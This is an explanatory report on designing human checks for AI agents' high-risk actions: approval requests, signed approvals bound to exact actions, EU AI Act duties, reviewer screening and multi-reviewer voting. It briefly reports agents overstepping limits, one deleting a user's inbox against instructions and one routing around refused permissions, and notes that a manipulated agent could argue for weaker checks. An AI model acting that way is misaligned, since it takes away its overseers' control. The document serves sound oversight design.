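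The agent may be able to explain why it wants a refusal, but it shouldn't argue its own case. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes letting an agent give the approver a reason of at most 280 characters. The approval software must show the reason as plain text, label it as an unverified claim, and keep it apart from the description of the action. Schrock worries that anyone who has manipulated the agent can also write the reason. The deployer's rules must also never lower the level of check because of what the agent wrote, or the agent could get a weaker check by finding the right words. The 280-character limit is a design rule, not an experimental finding, but it is easy to adopt and seems sensible.

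### Asking in time, with the power to refuse

A request to a reviewer is a check only if saying no prevents the action. If the agent files the court claim before the lawyer gets the request, the request is only a notification. Withdrawing the claim may still help, but the tenant has already received court papers.

Telling the agent to ask first does not guarantee that it will wait for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The system that carries out the action has to enforce the wait. In the association's case, the bank or the court-filing software should reject any instruction from the agent that arrives without an approval.

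On a long task, a single check at the end may also come too late. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps an agent can take between checks. If each step has at least a probability *p* of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, a run of *L* steps is entirely right with a probability of at least *p* to the power *L*. If *p* is 95%, the longest run that guarantees at least a 50% chance of being entirely right is 13 steps. Li and colleagues use this very lax 50% target only as an illustration. A deployer that wanted a 90% chance could allow only two steps between checks.

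A reviewer needs more options than approving or rejecting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some products offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the person attach comments or changes to an approval. A clerk who can't find the February statement should be able to ask for it, because a clerk who must answer yes or no without it has to guess.

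A reviewer's refusal must also stop the outcome, not just the particular request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary. This persistence is useful when the agent finds a way to finish a task without sensitive data, but harmful if a clerk stops the agent from denying a hardship claim and it then closes the claim as "abandoned".

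Silence should not count as approval either. In *counter-sign*, Kumaresan (2026) proposes giving every request a deadline and a default outcome. In one example, an agent asks to pay a supplier, nobody responds within 600 seconds, and the software rejects the payment and records why. For the hardship claim, the same default would block the refusal but leave the tenant waiting for relief, so the association should also pass the claim to another reviewer when the deadline expires.

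### What Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act expects

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4), a provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
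- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

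Li and colleagues note that the requirements work only if the overseer has the information and powers they presuppose. A clerk with a "reject" button and no bank statements can override the agent but has no basis for doing so. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve the next refusal unread. Article 14(4) does not set a minimum catch rate, so a deployer that wants one has to choose it.

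### Getting the reviewer to look

One way to counter automation bias is to have the reviewer reach an answer before seeing the agent's. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance on it. However, the reviewer has to repeat the agent's work. This is reasonable for a hardship claim, where a clerk might spend ten minutes adding up deposits, but not for a 40-dollar refund.

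Specific questions also make it harder to approve by reflex. A clerk can't answer "what was the tenant's average monthly income?" without looking it up. The evidence that such questions help is indirect. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers' comprehension scores rose from 57% with the shortest request to 82% with the fullest, while unsafe approvals fell, but they did not test whether asking questions improves comprehension. The questions also have to vary with the case, or reviewers will learn the usual answer.

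The case for a minimum reviewing time is weaker. In the same experiment, reviewers took longer over fuller requests, but with the organised version they approved fewer unsafe actions than with the log, and took about five seconds less. The information they were shown seems to have mattered more than the time they spent. A clerk who must wait 30 seconds before the button works can read email instead of the request. Schrock suggests recording how long approvals take and treating a cluster of very fast ones as a sign that nobody is reading. A reviewer who never refuses anything is another warning sign, but the agent may simply be making good decisions, and planting errors is a better way to check whether the reviewer would catch a bad one.

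Limits on volume have more support, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users of its programming agent had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved users who had let the agent approve everything automatically. Schrock would reserve signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions and leave the rest to automatic rules.

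But fewer prompts do not guarantee better reviews. Yan had one group of participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who approved every action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they often approved when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

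Yan's result suggests that a rule saves attention only when it decides the matter outright. If the association would never let its agent change a tenant's bank details, it should prohibit the change instead of asking a clerk each time. The result does not show that fewer prompts made people careless, because the groups also differed in other ways.

### Binding an approval to one exact action

A careful review is worth little if the agent can change the action afterwards. The agent might send a different letter from the one the clerk approved, or use an approval for a 500-dollar payment to release 5,000 dollars. The approval therefore has to be attached to the exact action, in a form the agent cannot edit.

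Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, propose a way to do this, using the example of an agent that books a flight:

1. The agent asks the airline's server to book a particular flight.
2. The server recognises that the request comes from an AI agent and checks its rules, which might require confirmation for any flight above 100 dollars. It holds the booking and replies with three links: one to the page where the user confirms, one to the details of the booking, and one where the agent can later collect the result.
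3. The user's browser opens the confirmation page, which a separate confirmation server runs, and the user logs in.
4. The confirmation server fetches the details directly from the airline. These include the flight number, the date and the price, and the airline has signed them digitally so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
5. The user accepts or rejects the booking. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the record to the airline.
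6. The airline completes or cancels the booking, and the agent collects the result.

The confirmation bypasses the agent, so the agent can't invent the user's consent or misreport the price. If the user wanted an economy seat and the agent asked for business class, the user may notice the mistake from the price of 1,200 dollars. But CHEQ confirms only what the agent asked for. For a hardship claim, the same process would show the clerk the exact refusal letter but not whether the tenant qualifies, so the association would have to add the evidence itself.

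CHEQ is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Rosenberg and colleagues last revised it on 19 October 2025, leaving the details of the signatures undecided. It expired on 22 April 2026 without entering any of the streams that lead to publication.

Schrock's proposal, also an Internet-Draft, was written for a company that develops the scheme. It fills in much of what CHEQ leaves open. The software reduces the full action to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the amount. The approver then signs a record containing the hash, an expiry time (15 minutes away in Schrock's example) and a number that works only once. The signing key stays on the approver's own device. The bank's system should refuse the payment if the agent has changed it, because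 the hash will no longer match, or if the agent presents the same approval again.

The main weakness is that a dishonest or faulty system could display one payment while the approver signs another, and the signature would still be genuine. Schrock therefore requires the software to build the display from the same data it hashes and, for high-value actions, to show the amount and recipient on a second, independent screen. The protection is strongest when the system that carries out the action checks the approval itself. If a separate program between the agent and the bank does the checking, whoever controls that program can bypass the check.

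A signed approval also differs from proof that an agent's authority comes from a real person. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a record that traces this authority back to someone whose identity a biometric check has confirmed. Such a record could show which manager set up the association's agent, but not whether anyone approved a particular refusal. Even a signed approval of that refusal proves only that someone used the clerk's key to approve it, not that the clerk read the bank statements.

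### A poor and a good request for the hardship claim

Suppose the association has replaced its vague "genuine hardship" policy with a rule that grants relief to tenants whose income averaged less than $1,800 a month over the last three months. The agent proposes to refuse a claim because it calculates an average of $2,050.

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Refuse claim 2207?" | Send the attached refusal letter today and restart the collection of arrears on Monday |
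| Rule | "Over the income limit" | The full text of the rule, including its definition of income |
| Evidence | "Income averages 2,050 dollars" | The three bank statements, showing deposits of 1,500 dollars in January, 1,500 in February, and 1,500 and 1,650 in March |
| Uncertainty | "Confidence: 96%" | Nobody has asked the tenant about the second deposit in March |
| If the decision is wrong | Nothing | A tenant who qualifies loses relief and may face a court claim for arrears |
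| Question | "Approve?" | "Which deposits count as income, and what is the monthly average?" |
| Possible answers | Yes or no | Approve, refuse, ask the tenant for more information, or pass the claim to a colleague |

The March statement shows that the 1,650 dollars came from the tenant's own savings account, so it isn't income. The true average is 1,500 dollars, and the tenant qualifies. A clerk with the poor request could stop the refusal only by luck or general suspicion, and seeing the 96% would make the clerk less suspicious.

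With the good request, the clerk first sees the rule, the statements and the question, and works out an average of 1,500 dollars. The software shows the agent's figure and the proposed letter only after that. Because the two figures differ, the software holds the letter until someone resolves the discrepancy. If the clerk had found the refusal correct, the approval would have covered only that letter, and any later change by the agent would have required a new approval.

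## Using one screened reviewer

A single screened reviewer is usually the cheapest human check a deployer can get, and its value depends heavily on the screening. The deployer confirms the reviewer's identity, tests them on cases with known answers, mixes more such cases into their live work, and removes them if their accuracy falls. Most research on these methods comes from crowdsourcing, in which companies pay many people online to do small tasks such as labelling pictures. In interviews for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021), participants called quality control one of their biggest concerns when designing tasks.

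### Proof of identity

An online identity check usually takes a few minutes. On Mindrift, the platform where the Dutch data company Toloka recruits freelancers, an applicant uploads a government ID and takes a selfie, and an outside company runs the check. According to Mindrift's *Let's get real*, freelancers don't have to repeat the check unless a problem arises with their account.

An identity check at sign-up establishes who opened the account, but not who is reviewing refunds from it six months later. Toloka's (2026) terms for freelancers forbid them to share, sell or transfer their accounts and allow the company to recheck identities at any time, but the terms don't show how often people break the ban. A deployer that worries about impersonation could ask for a new selfie before randomly chosen batches of work. Known-answer items may expose a stand-in who is less accurate than the account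 holder, but they won't expose an equally accurate one, who could still see tenants' bank details if the work involves them.

### The qualification test

The housing association might test applicants on 20 past refunds whose correct outcome it knows, and accept anyone who judges at least 18 correctly. Someone who is right 95% of the time passes about 92% of the time. Someone who is right only 80% of the time still passes about 21% of the time, which is the sum of the chances of making no mistakes (1.2%), one mistake (5.8%) and two mistakes (13.7%). Longer tests with the same 90% pass mark separate the two much better:

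| Pass mark | Chance of passing if right 95% of the time | Chance of passing if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 92% | 21% |
| 45 of 50 | 96% | 5% |
| 90 of 100 | 99% | 0.6% |

The quality of the people who pass also depends on who applies. If four in five applicants are right only 80% of the time and the rest are right 95% of the time, nearly half of those who pass the 20-item test come from the weaker group. Retakes raise that share, because a weaker applicant who gets three attempts, with new items each time, has an even chance of passing at least once.

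A short test of harder items can work as well as a longer test. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good and poor workers on a crowdsourcing platform differed significantly on the harder tasks and very little on the easy ones. Suppose good clerks get 90% of hard refunds right, weak clerks get 60%, and both get all the easy ones right. On a test of 20 hard refunds with a pass mark of 16, about 96% of good clerks and 5% of weak ones pass, which matches the 50-item test in the table.

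An easy test item might be a refund of 400 dollars to a tenant who overpaid by 40. A hard one might be two equal payments that look like a duplicate but cover different months. The test should also cover the different questions in the task, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises. A clerk who has only seen tenants pay by card may not know what to do when a benefits office pays part of the rent.

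An applicant can pass a screening test without reading it if nearly all the refunds in it are correct. If 5% of the agent's refunds are wrong and the test has the same mix, only one of its 20 items is wrong, so an applicant who approves everything gets 19 right. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, cites a study by El Maarry and colleagues which found that highly skewed answers are the biggest threat to this kind of testing. The association should therefore make about half of the test refunds wrong. It should also score the wrong and correct refunds separately, because a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a clerk misses wrong refunds or stops too many correct ones.

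### Known-answer items in live work

A person who tries hard during a test may stop trying afterwards, so the deployer should keep mixing unmarked items with known answers into the reviewer's work. Practice varies on how many to use. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) describes a study that paid online workers to judge references in Wikidata, a free database. Two of every six references had known answers, and the researchers marked a worker's contributions for rejection if the worker's answers to those didn't match. This is thorough, but it uses a third of the paid work for testing.

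*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that requires far fewer known-answer items. The number is the square root of the number of answers a worker gives, so a clerk who reviews 400 refunds would get 20 and one who reviews 10,000 would get 100. The rule comes from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. It probably provides too few items for a deployer that needs to know how often a clerk catches errors, because only the items that contain an error can be used to measure that.

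Known-answer items also become less useful with reuse. If the pool is small, workers see the same items repeatedly and flag them. Experts can write new ones, or software can generate them, for instance by altering a correct refund so that the second payment belongs to a neighbour. The association could also train the clerk with some items by giving the right answer straight away, but it then has to retire those items.

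Continued testing removes most of the weak clerks who passed the first test by luck. Suppose the association removes anyone who gets fewer than 45 of the next 50 known-answer items right. Only 1% of applicants with 80% accuracy pass both the 20-item test and this one, compared with 89% of those with 95% accuracy. But if the association applies this rule to every block of 50 items, it will remove about a third of the 95%-accurate clerks within ten blocks, because each has a 4% chance of failing any one block.

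*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) warns that firing many good workers can give an employer a bad reputation and make it harder to attract others. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, therefore calculate a confidence interval for each worker's error rate and use it to decide whom to remove. A clerk who gets 45 of 50 items right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so one such result is weak evidence. The association could combine results from several blocks and remove a clerk only when even the top of the range is too low. It should also check recent results separately, because a clerk with a long good record could be careless for months before the total showed it.

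### What one check achieves

Suppose the clerk from the refund example still catches 80% of errors but wrongly stops 5% of correct decisions instead of 2%. If the agent gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the residual error rate is still about 1.1%, but the clerk now stops about 48 correct decisions instead of 19. The table shows the results when the same clerk checks more accurate agents.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct decisions stopped | Residual error rate | Share of stops that are real errors |
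|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 47.5 | 1.1% | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 49.5 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.02% | 1.6% |

As errors become rarer, the clerk catches fewer of them but still stops about as many correct decisions. With one error per 1,000 decisions, the clerk stops about 62 correct decisions for each error caught.

The residual error rate leaves out the correct decisions that the clerk stopped. If a stop is final, the clerk in the first row lets 10 wrong decisions through and blocks about 48 correct ones, which makes 58 bad outcomes. Without the clerk there would have been 50. At these rates, a clerk whose stops are final reduces the total number of mistakes only if the agent is wrong more than about 5.9% of the time. (That is the error rate at which the errors caught equal the correct decisions stopped.)

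A stop should therefore send the decision for a second look instead of cancelling it. But if the agent is good, whoever takes that second look will see mostly false alarms and may start dismissing them all. Better training can help. For an agent that makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, cutting the clerk's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% prevents about 40 false alarms. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% stops only 1.5 more errors, so it helps more only if a missed error does more than about 26 times as much harm as a false alarm.

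### Services that let an agent call a reviewer

A deployer without suitable staff can buy reviews from outside. Toloka opened early access to one such service, Tendem, in November 2025. Agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools.

According to Toloka's *Connect Human Experts to Claude & ChatGPT via MCP* (2026), the user asks the agent to use Tendem, which proposes a price within ten minutes and charges nothing until the user accepts it. An expert then does the work, software checks it, and a second person compares it with the original requirements. The agent receives the result with its sources and a quality score, usually within hours. Toloka's *Human expertise on tap for your AI agent* advertises that the agent can do other things while it waits, so if the task is to review a payment, the deployer has to make sure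 the agent doesn't make that payment before the result arrives.

Some alternatives are cheaper. MCP has a built-in feature that pauses a tool to ask the software's user a question. Toloka's *Human-in-the-loop for AI agents* also mentions open-source programs that send an agent's question to a single user over the chat service Discord. With either option, the person who answers is screened only if the deployer screens them.

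Tendem's reviewers are screened. *Tendem* (Chernyshev, Artemova et al., 2025), Toloka's own paper on the service, reports that experts take tests and exams before joining, and that Toloka trains them and keeps checking their work. The paper doesn't give a pass mark or the share of errors that reviewers catch. Mindrift lists a CV review, a short unpaid assessment and the identity check as its steps for freelancers in general. Toloka's launch announcement, *Tendem introduces a new standard for getting work done better and faster* (2025), adds that Toloka had already vetted the experts' skills through its other data services.

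The reviewers' level of expertise is less clear. Toloka promises "Domain PhDs and senior practitioners, not generalists" and says it matches them to tasks by field, track record and availability. But one role advertised for Tendem, Mindrift's *Freelance AI Agent Assistant*, was open to students and graduates in any field with some data annotation experience, and offered up to 10 dollars an hour. Mindrift's *Freelance Full-Stack Web App Developer*, also for Tendem, offered 60 dollars. The claims and the advertisements could be accurate for different tasks, but a deployer who wants a refund checked shouldn't assume that a senior accountant will do it. The lower-paid role also involves using language models as "copilots", so the reviewer may be relying on another AI system.

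Toloka promises much less in its published terms than in its advertising. In the customer agreement for its self-service data-labelling platform, Toloka (2025) calls itself a neutral host that neither supervises the people who do the work nor guarantees the results. The customer is solely responsible for any decision that uses the results, and Toloka offers remedies such as rework, a replacement or a service credit. The agreement also bars customers from using results to help make housing decisions without "appropriate human review", and it is unclear whether the purchased check would count as such review. Tendem's terms may differ, but a deployer should look for the same clauses in them before relying on Tendem.

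Companies that sell the service also disagree about whether it suits high-stakes decisions. Nebius, a cloud company that markets Tendem with Toloka, advertises "minimizing liability in high-stakes environments". But Toloka writes that one person's opinion "is not sufficient for high-stakes decisions", and Chernyshev and colleagues list both high-stakes decisions and regulated advice as out of scope. It is safer to treat both uses as out of scope.

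### Evidence on paid online reviewers

Toloka's own trial appears to be the only published test of Tendem. Chernyshev and colleagues gave 94 tasks, such as collecting business contacts and writing market reports, to Tendem, to Upwork freelancers, and to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Human raters, who didn't know who or what had produced each result, judged 74.5% of Tendem's results good enough to deliver, 53.2% of the freelancers', and 40.4% of ChatGPT Agent's. They rated 8.5% of Tendem's results bad, compared with 21.3% of the freelancers'.

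The gap between Tendem and the freelancers is too large to put down to chance, but the comparison favours Tendem somewhat because the researchers chose the cheapest acceptable freelancer for each task. Only one rater judged each result. The AI system dates from 2025, so newer agents might do much better. Most importantly, the trial measured how well people and AI complete a job together, not how often a reviewer catches an agent's mistake. A quarter of the tasks still didn't produce something ready to deliver.

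Paying reviewers can make checking less careful. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* notes that payment may attract workers who lack the skill or motivation to do the work well. Paying by the case also rewards speed. If the association pays 50 cents for each refund checked, a clerk who spends two minutes on each earns 15 dollars an hour, while one who clicks "approve" after ten seconds earns 180 dollars.

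Known-answer items can counter this incentive if the penalty for missing one is large enough. At 15 dollars an hour, the clerk who doesn't read saves about 46 cents' worth of time per refund. If 1 in 20 refunds is a planted error and a careful clerk would catch 80% of those, the clerk who doesn't read still comes out ahead unless each missed error costs them more than about 11 dollars. The penalty could be a lost bonus or the loss of future work. Losing future work may be a weak threat on platforms like Mindrift, where Toloka guarantees no minimum amount of work.

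Toloka also pays freelancers only for work that it or the customer accepts. This is a reasonable protection against poor work, but a deployer that rejects reviews for disagreeing with the agent will teach its reviewers to approve.

The way people work is another source of evidence. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* describes software that records workers' behaviour during a task and uses it to predict errors and cheating. It quotes a 2016 finding by Kazai and Zitouni that using data on the behaviour of trusted workers almost doubled accuracy in some tasks. Toloka's terms allow it to record keystrokes, internet use and time spent on certain tasks. These records are most useful for spotting people who don't try, because a clerk who reads every line of the rent ledger but misunderstands it will still look diligent.

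### The 40-dollar refund

A screened clerk is well suited to checking the refund. The rule is clear, the evidence fits on a page, the association has plenty of past cases to test people on, and it can usually correct a mistake. When the clerk approves a refund, the association knows that an identified person with a measured accuracy on similar refunds was responsible for checking it. Nobody gives a second opinion or puts a professional licence at stake, but neither safeguard matters much for a 40-dollar refund.

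But if the agent is wrong 3% of the time, having the clerk check every refund costs more than it saves. An outside service would probably cost even more. In *Tendem*, the median task cost 32 dollars and took about 16 hours. Those tasks were larger than a refund check, but at that price, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would be worth the fee only if each error would lose more than about 1,300 dollars.

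Checking a random sample is enough when each error is small and reversible, the association can go back and correct similar cases, and it mainly needs to know whether the agent is working properly. The association should choose the sample after the agent has committed to its proposals, so that the agent's behaviour cannot depend on which refunds the clerk will see.

The number of refunds the clerk flags is not the number of errors. In a sample of 200 refunds with a 3% error rate, a clerk with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags about 15, of which only 5 are wrong. Taken at face value, this suggests an error rate of about 7%. The clerk's results on known-answer items allow a correction:

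true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (7.25% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 3%. With only 200 refunds, the corrected figure could easily be wrong by several percentage points. A more precise method is to have a senior colleague settle the flagged refunds and divide the number of confirmed errors by the clerk's catch rate. Even if the colleague confirms none, the true error rate could be as high as 1.9%.

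Checking a sample does little to protect an individual tenant, since most refunds go out unchecked. The association should also check every refund above an amount that would be a serious loss, and every refund to a tenant in arrears. It should check all refunds for a while after changing the agent's model or the refund rules, because earlier samples may no longer describe how the agent behaves.

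## Requiring agreement between several reviewers

When one screened reviewer would miss too many errors, a deployer can ask several people to judge the same decision separately and proceed only if enough of them approve. If their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4%. But people tend to miss the same errors, and evidence from nurses who check medicines in pairs suggests a much smaller benefit.

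### Choosing the rule

Suppose the housing association has several clerks check each refusal of hardship relief that its agent proposes. The association must decide how many clerks to ask, how many must approve the refusal, whether they see each other's answers, and who decides when they disagree.

The table compares rules for 1,000 proposed refusals, of which 50 are wrong. Each clerk catches 80% of the wrong refusals and wrongly stops 5% of the correct ones. The clerks' mistakes are independent, so when one clerk gets a case wrong, another is no more likely to get it wrong too.

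| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong refusals missed | Correct refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk decides | 80% | 5% | 10 | 48 |
| Two clerks, and one objection blocks | 96% | 9.8% | 2 | 93 |
| Three clerks, and the majority decides | 89.6% | 0.7% | 5 | 7 |
| Three clerks, and one objection blocks | 99.2% | 14.3% | 0.4 | 135 |

If one objection blocks a refusal, very few errors get through, but every extra clerk is another person who can object wrongly. A majority of three misses fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms than a single clerk, because two clerks have to make the same mistake for it to affect the outcome. Compared with that majority, two clerks who can each block a refusal catch about 3 more errors and raise about 86 more false alarms. Leaving aside the clerks' pay, the two-clerk rule is better only if a missed error does more than about 27 times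 as much harm as a false alarm.

If two clerks disagree and a third has the last word, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, since the third vote matters only when the first two differ. The association might believe that it has a 96% catch rate because one objection blocks, when its real catch rate is 89.6%. The first two clerks disagree on about 11% of the refusals, so at 3 dollars a review this arrangement costs about 6.30 dollars on average, compared with 9 dollars for asking three clerks every time. The third clerk has to judge the case without seeing the other two answers, or the vote is no longer independent.

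### Condorcet's jury theorem

The 89.6% in the table is an example of a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If three reviewers are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With *p* at 80%, this gives 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6%. With five such reviewers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows, as long as each member is independent and more likely to be right than wrong.

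If each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, adding reviewers makes the majority decision less accurate. Three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority decision only 35.2% of the time.

High average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the clerks are right about 90% of ordinary hardship claims but only 40% of those with an unusual feature, such as a transfer between the tenant's own accounts, and one claim in five is unusual. Each clerk is then right 80% of the time. A majority of three is right 84.8% of the time, instead of the 89.6% expected if each clerk were 80% accurate on every claim, and a majority of five is right only 85.7% of the time. A very large panel would fall back to 80%, because it would get every ordinary claim right and every unusual one wrong. Training the clerks on unusual claims would help more than hiring a fourth and fifth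 clerk.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

The clerks in that example never speak to each other, but they still tend to make mistakes on the same claims because some claims are hard for everyone. If two reviewers each miss a share *q* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

The first term is the share of errors both reviewers would miss by coincidence. The second is the extra share they both miss because their misses are correlated. (If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, q × (1 − q) is the variance of one reviewer's result, and multiplying it by *r* gives the covariance of the two reviewers' results.) When *r* is 0, the misses are unrelated, and when it is 1, the reviewers always miss the same errors.

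The table applies this to two clerks who each miss 20% of errors and wrongly stop 5% of correct refusals. An objection from either clerk blocks a refusal. The table assumes the same correlation for both kinds of mistake.

| Correlation *r* | Both clerks miss an error | At least one clerk stops a correct refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 9.8% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

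At a correlation of 0.5, the second clerk cuts missed errors from 20% to 12%, half the improvement that independent clerks would bring. False alarms also rise less than with independent clerks, because the two tend to object to the same correct refusals. At a correlation of 1, the clerks always agree, so the association gains nothing by paying for the second.

A deployer can estimate *r* by giving both clerks the same known-answer items. If each clerk misses 20 out of 100 planted errors, and both miss the same 12, *r* is 0.5. A few dozen items are too few for a reliable estimate, but they can show that two clerks miss nearly all the same errors.

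Correlated errors often come from something the reviewers share, such as their training or a misleading document. If both see the agent's answer first, automation bias pushes them in the same direction. A shared AI tool can have the same effect. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds or giving them different evidence should therefore help more than adding people.

### Weighting reviewers by their accuracy

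A simple majority gives a careless clerk the same vote as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how accurate each reviewer is, even when nobody knows the correct answers. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer on each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate.
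3. Recalculate the probability that each decision is wrong, giving more weight to the reviewers with better rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The third step starts with the odds that the decision was wrong before anyone checked it. Each objection multiplies those odds by the reviewer's catch rate divided by their false alarm rate. Each approval multiplies them by the share of errors the reviewer misses divided by the share of correct decisions they approve.

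Suppose 5% of the agent's refusals are wrong. One strong clerk catches 90% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate, and two weak clerks each catch 60% with a 20% false alarm rate. If the strong clerk objects and the two weak ones approve, the odds that the refusal is wrong are multiplied by 18 and then halved twice, which gives a probability of about 19%. If one of the weak clerks objects and the other two clerks approve, the probability is only about 0.8%. A majority vote would uphold both refusals.

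The method needs many cases that several people have judged, so it suits a deployer with a steady flow of similar decisions. In its basic form, it also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another among cases with the same true answer. If most of the clerks wrongly count savings transfers as income, the method will treat their answer as correct and lower the rating of the one clerk who gets it right. Known-answer items protect against this because their correct answers are set in advance and don't depend on the majority.

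### Why raw agreement can mislead

Two reviewers can agree most of the time simply because nearly every decision is correct. Suppose two clerks judge the same 1,000 refusals. They both approve 910, both object to 10, and disagree about 80, so they agree 92% of the time. But each clerk approved 95% of the refusals, and two people who each approved 95% at random would agree 90.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

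kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement corrected for chance is (92% − 90.5%) ÷ (100% − 90.5%), or about 0.16, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. At least one clerk objected to 90 of the refusals, but both objected to only 10 of them.

For comparison, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report a kappa of 0.71, which they call substantial agreement, between two researchers who separately chose studies for their review. The two researchers settled their differences by discussion.

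A deployer shouldn't set a target for kappa without also looking at accuracy, because an association that rewarded agreement would give its clerks a reason to copy each other. Two clerks who copy each other have a kappa of 1. Two independent clerks who each catch 80% of errors and wrongly stop 5% of correct refusals have a kappa of only about 0.33 when 5% of the refusals are wrong.

### One radiologist or two

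Breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence on when to use a second reviewer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared standard double reading, without AI, with a system in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Those scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

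The analysis covered 105,915 women randomly assigned to the two groups. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (the catch rate for cancers) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
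| Specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Because specificity was equal, the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers were not found by calling back more healthy women. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist commenting for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), says the AI-supported system reduced reading workload by 44%. If that figure refers to individual readings, two radiologists read about 12% of the examinations in the AI-supported group.

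AusDoc's headline overstates what the trial established about interval cancers. The 12% fall amounts to about 11 fewer women with such a cancer, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did. The difference in sensitivity is better supported, because a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

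MASAI can't show that one radiologist is as good as two on low-risk examinations, because the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and the trial had no group in which the AI only sorted the examinations. The marks may have produced most of the gain, and two radiologists who both had them might have done even better. Miranda Gómez adds that the trial used one AI system, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

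The trial supports sending only the riskiest cases to a second reviewer. A housing association could copy the design, but it would first need a risk score as well tested as the one in the trial. Even with standard double reading, two trained radiologists let through about a quarter of the cancers that later came to light, although some of those may have developed after the screening.

### Double-checking medicines

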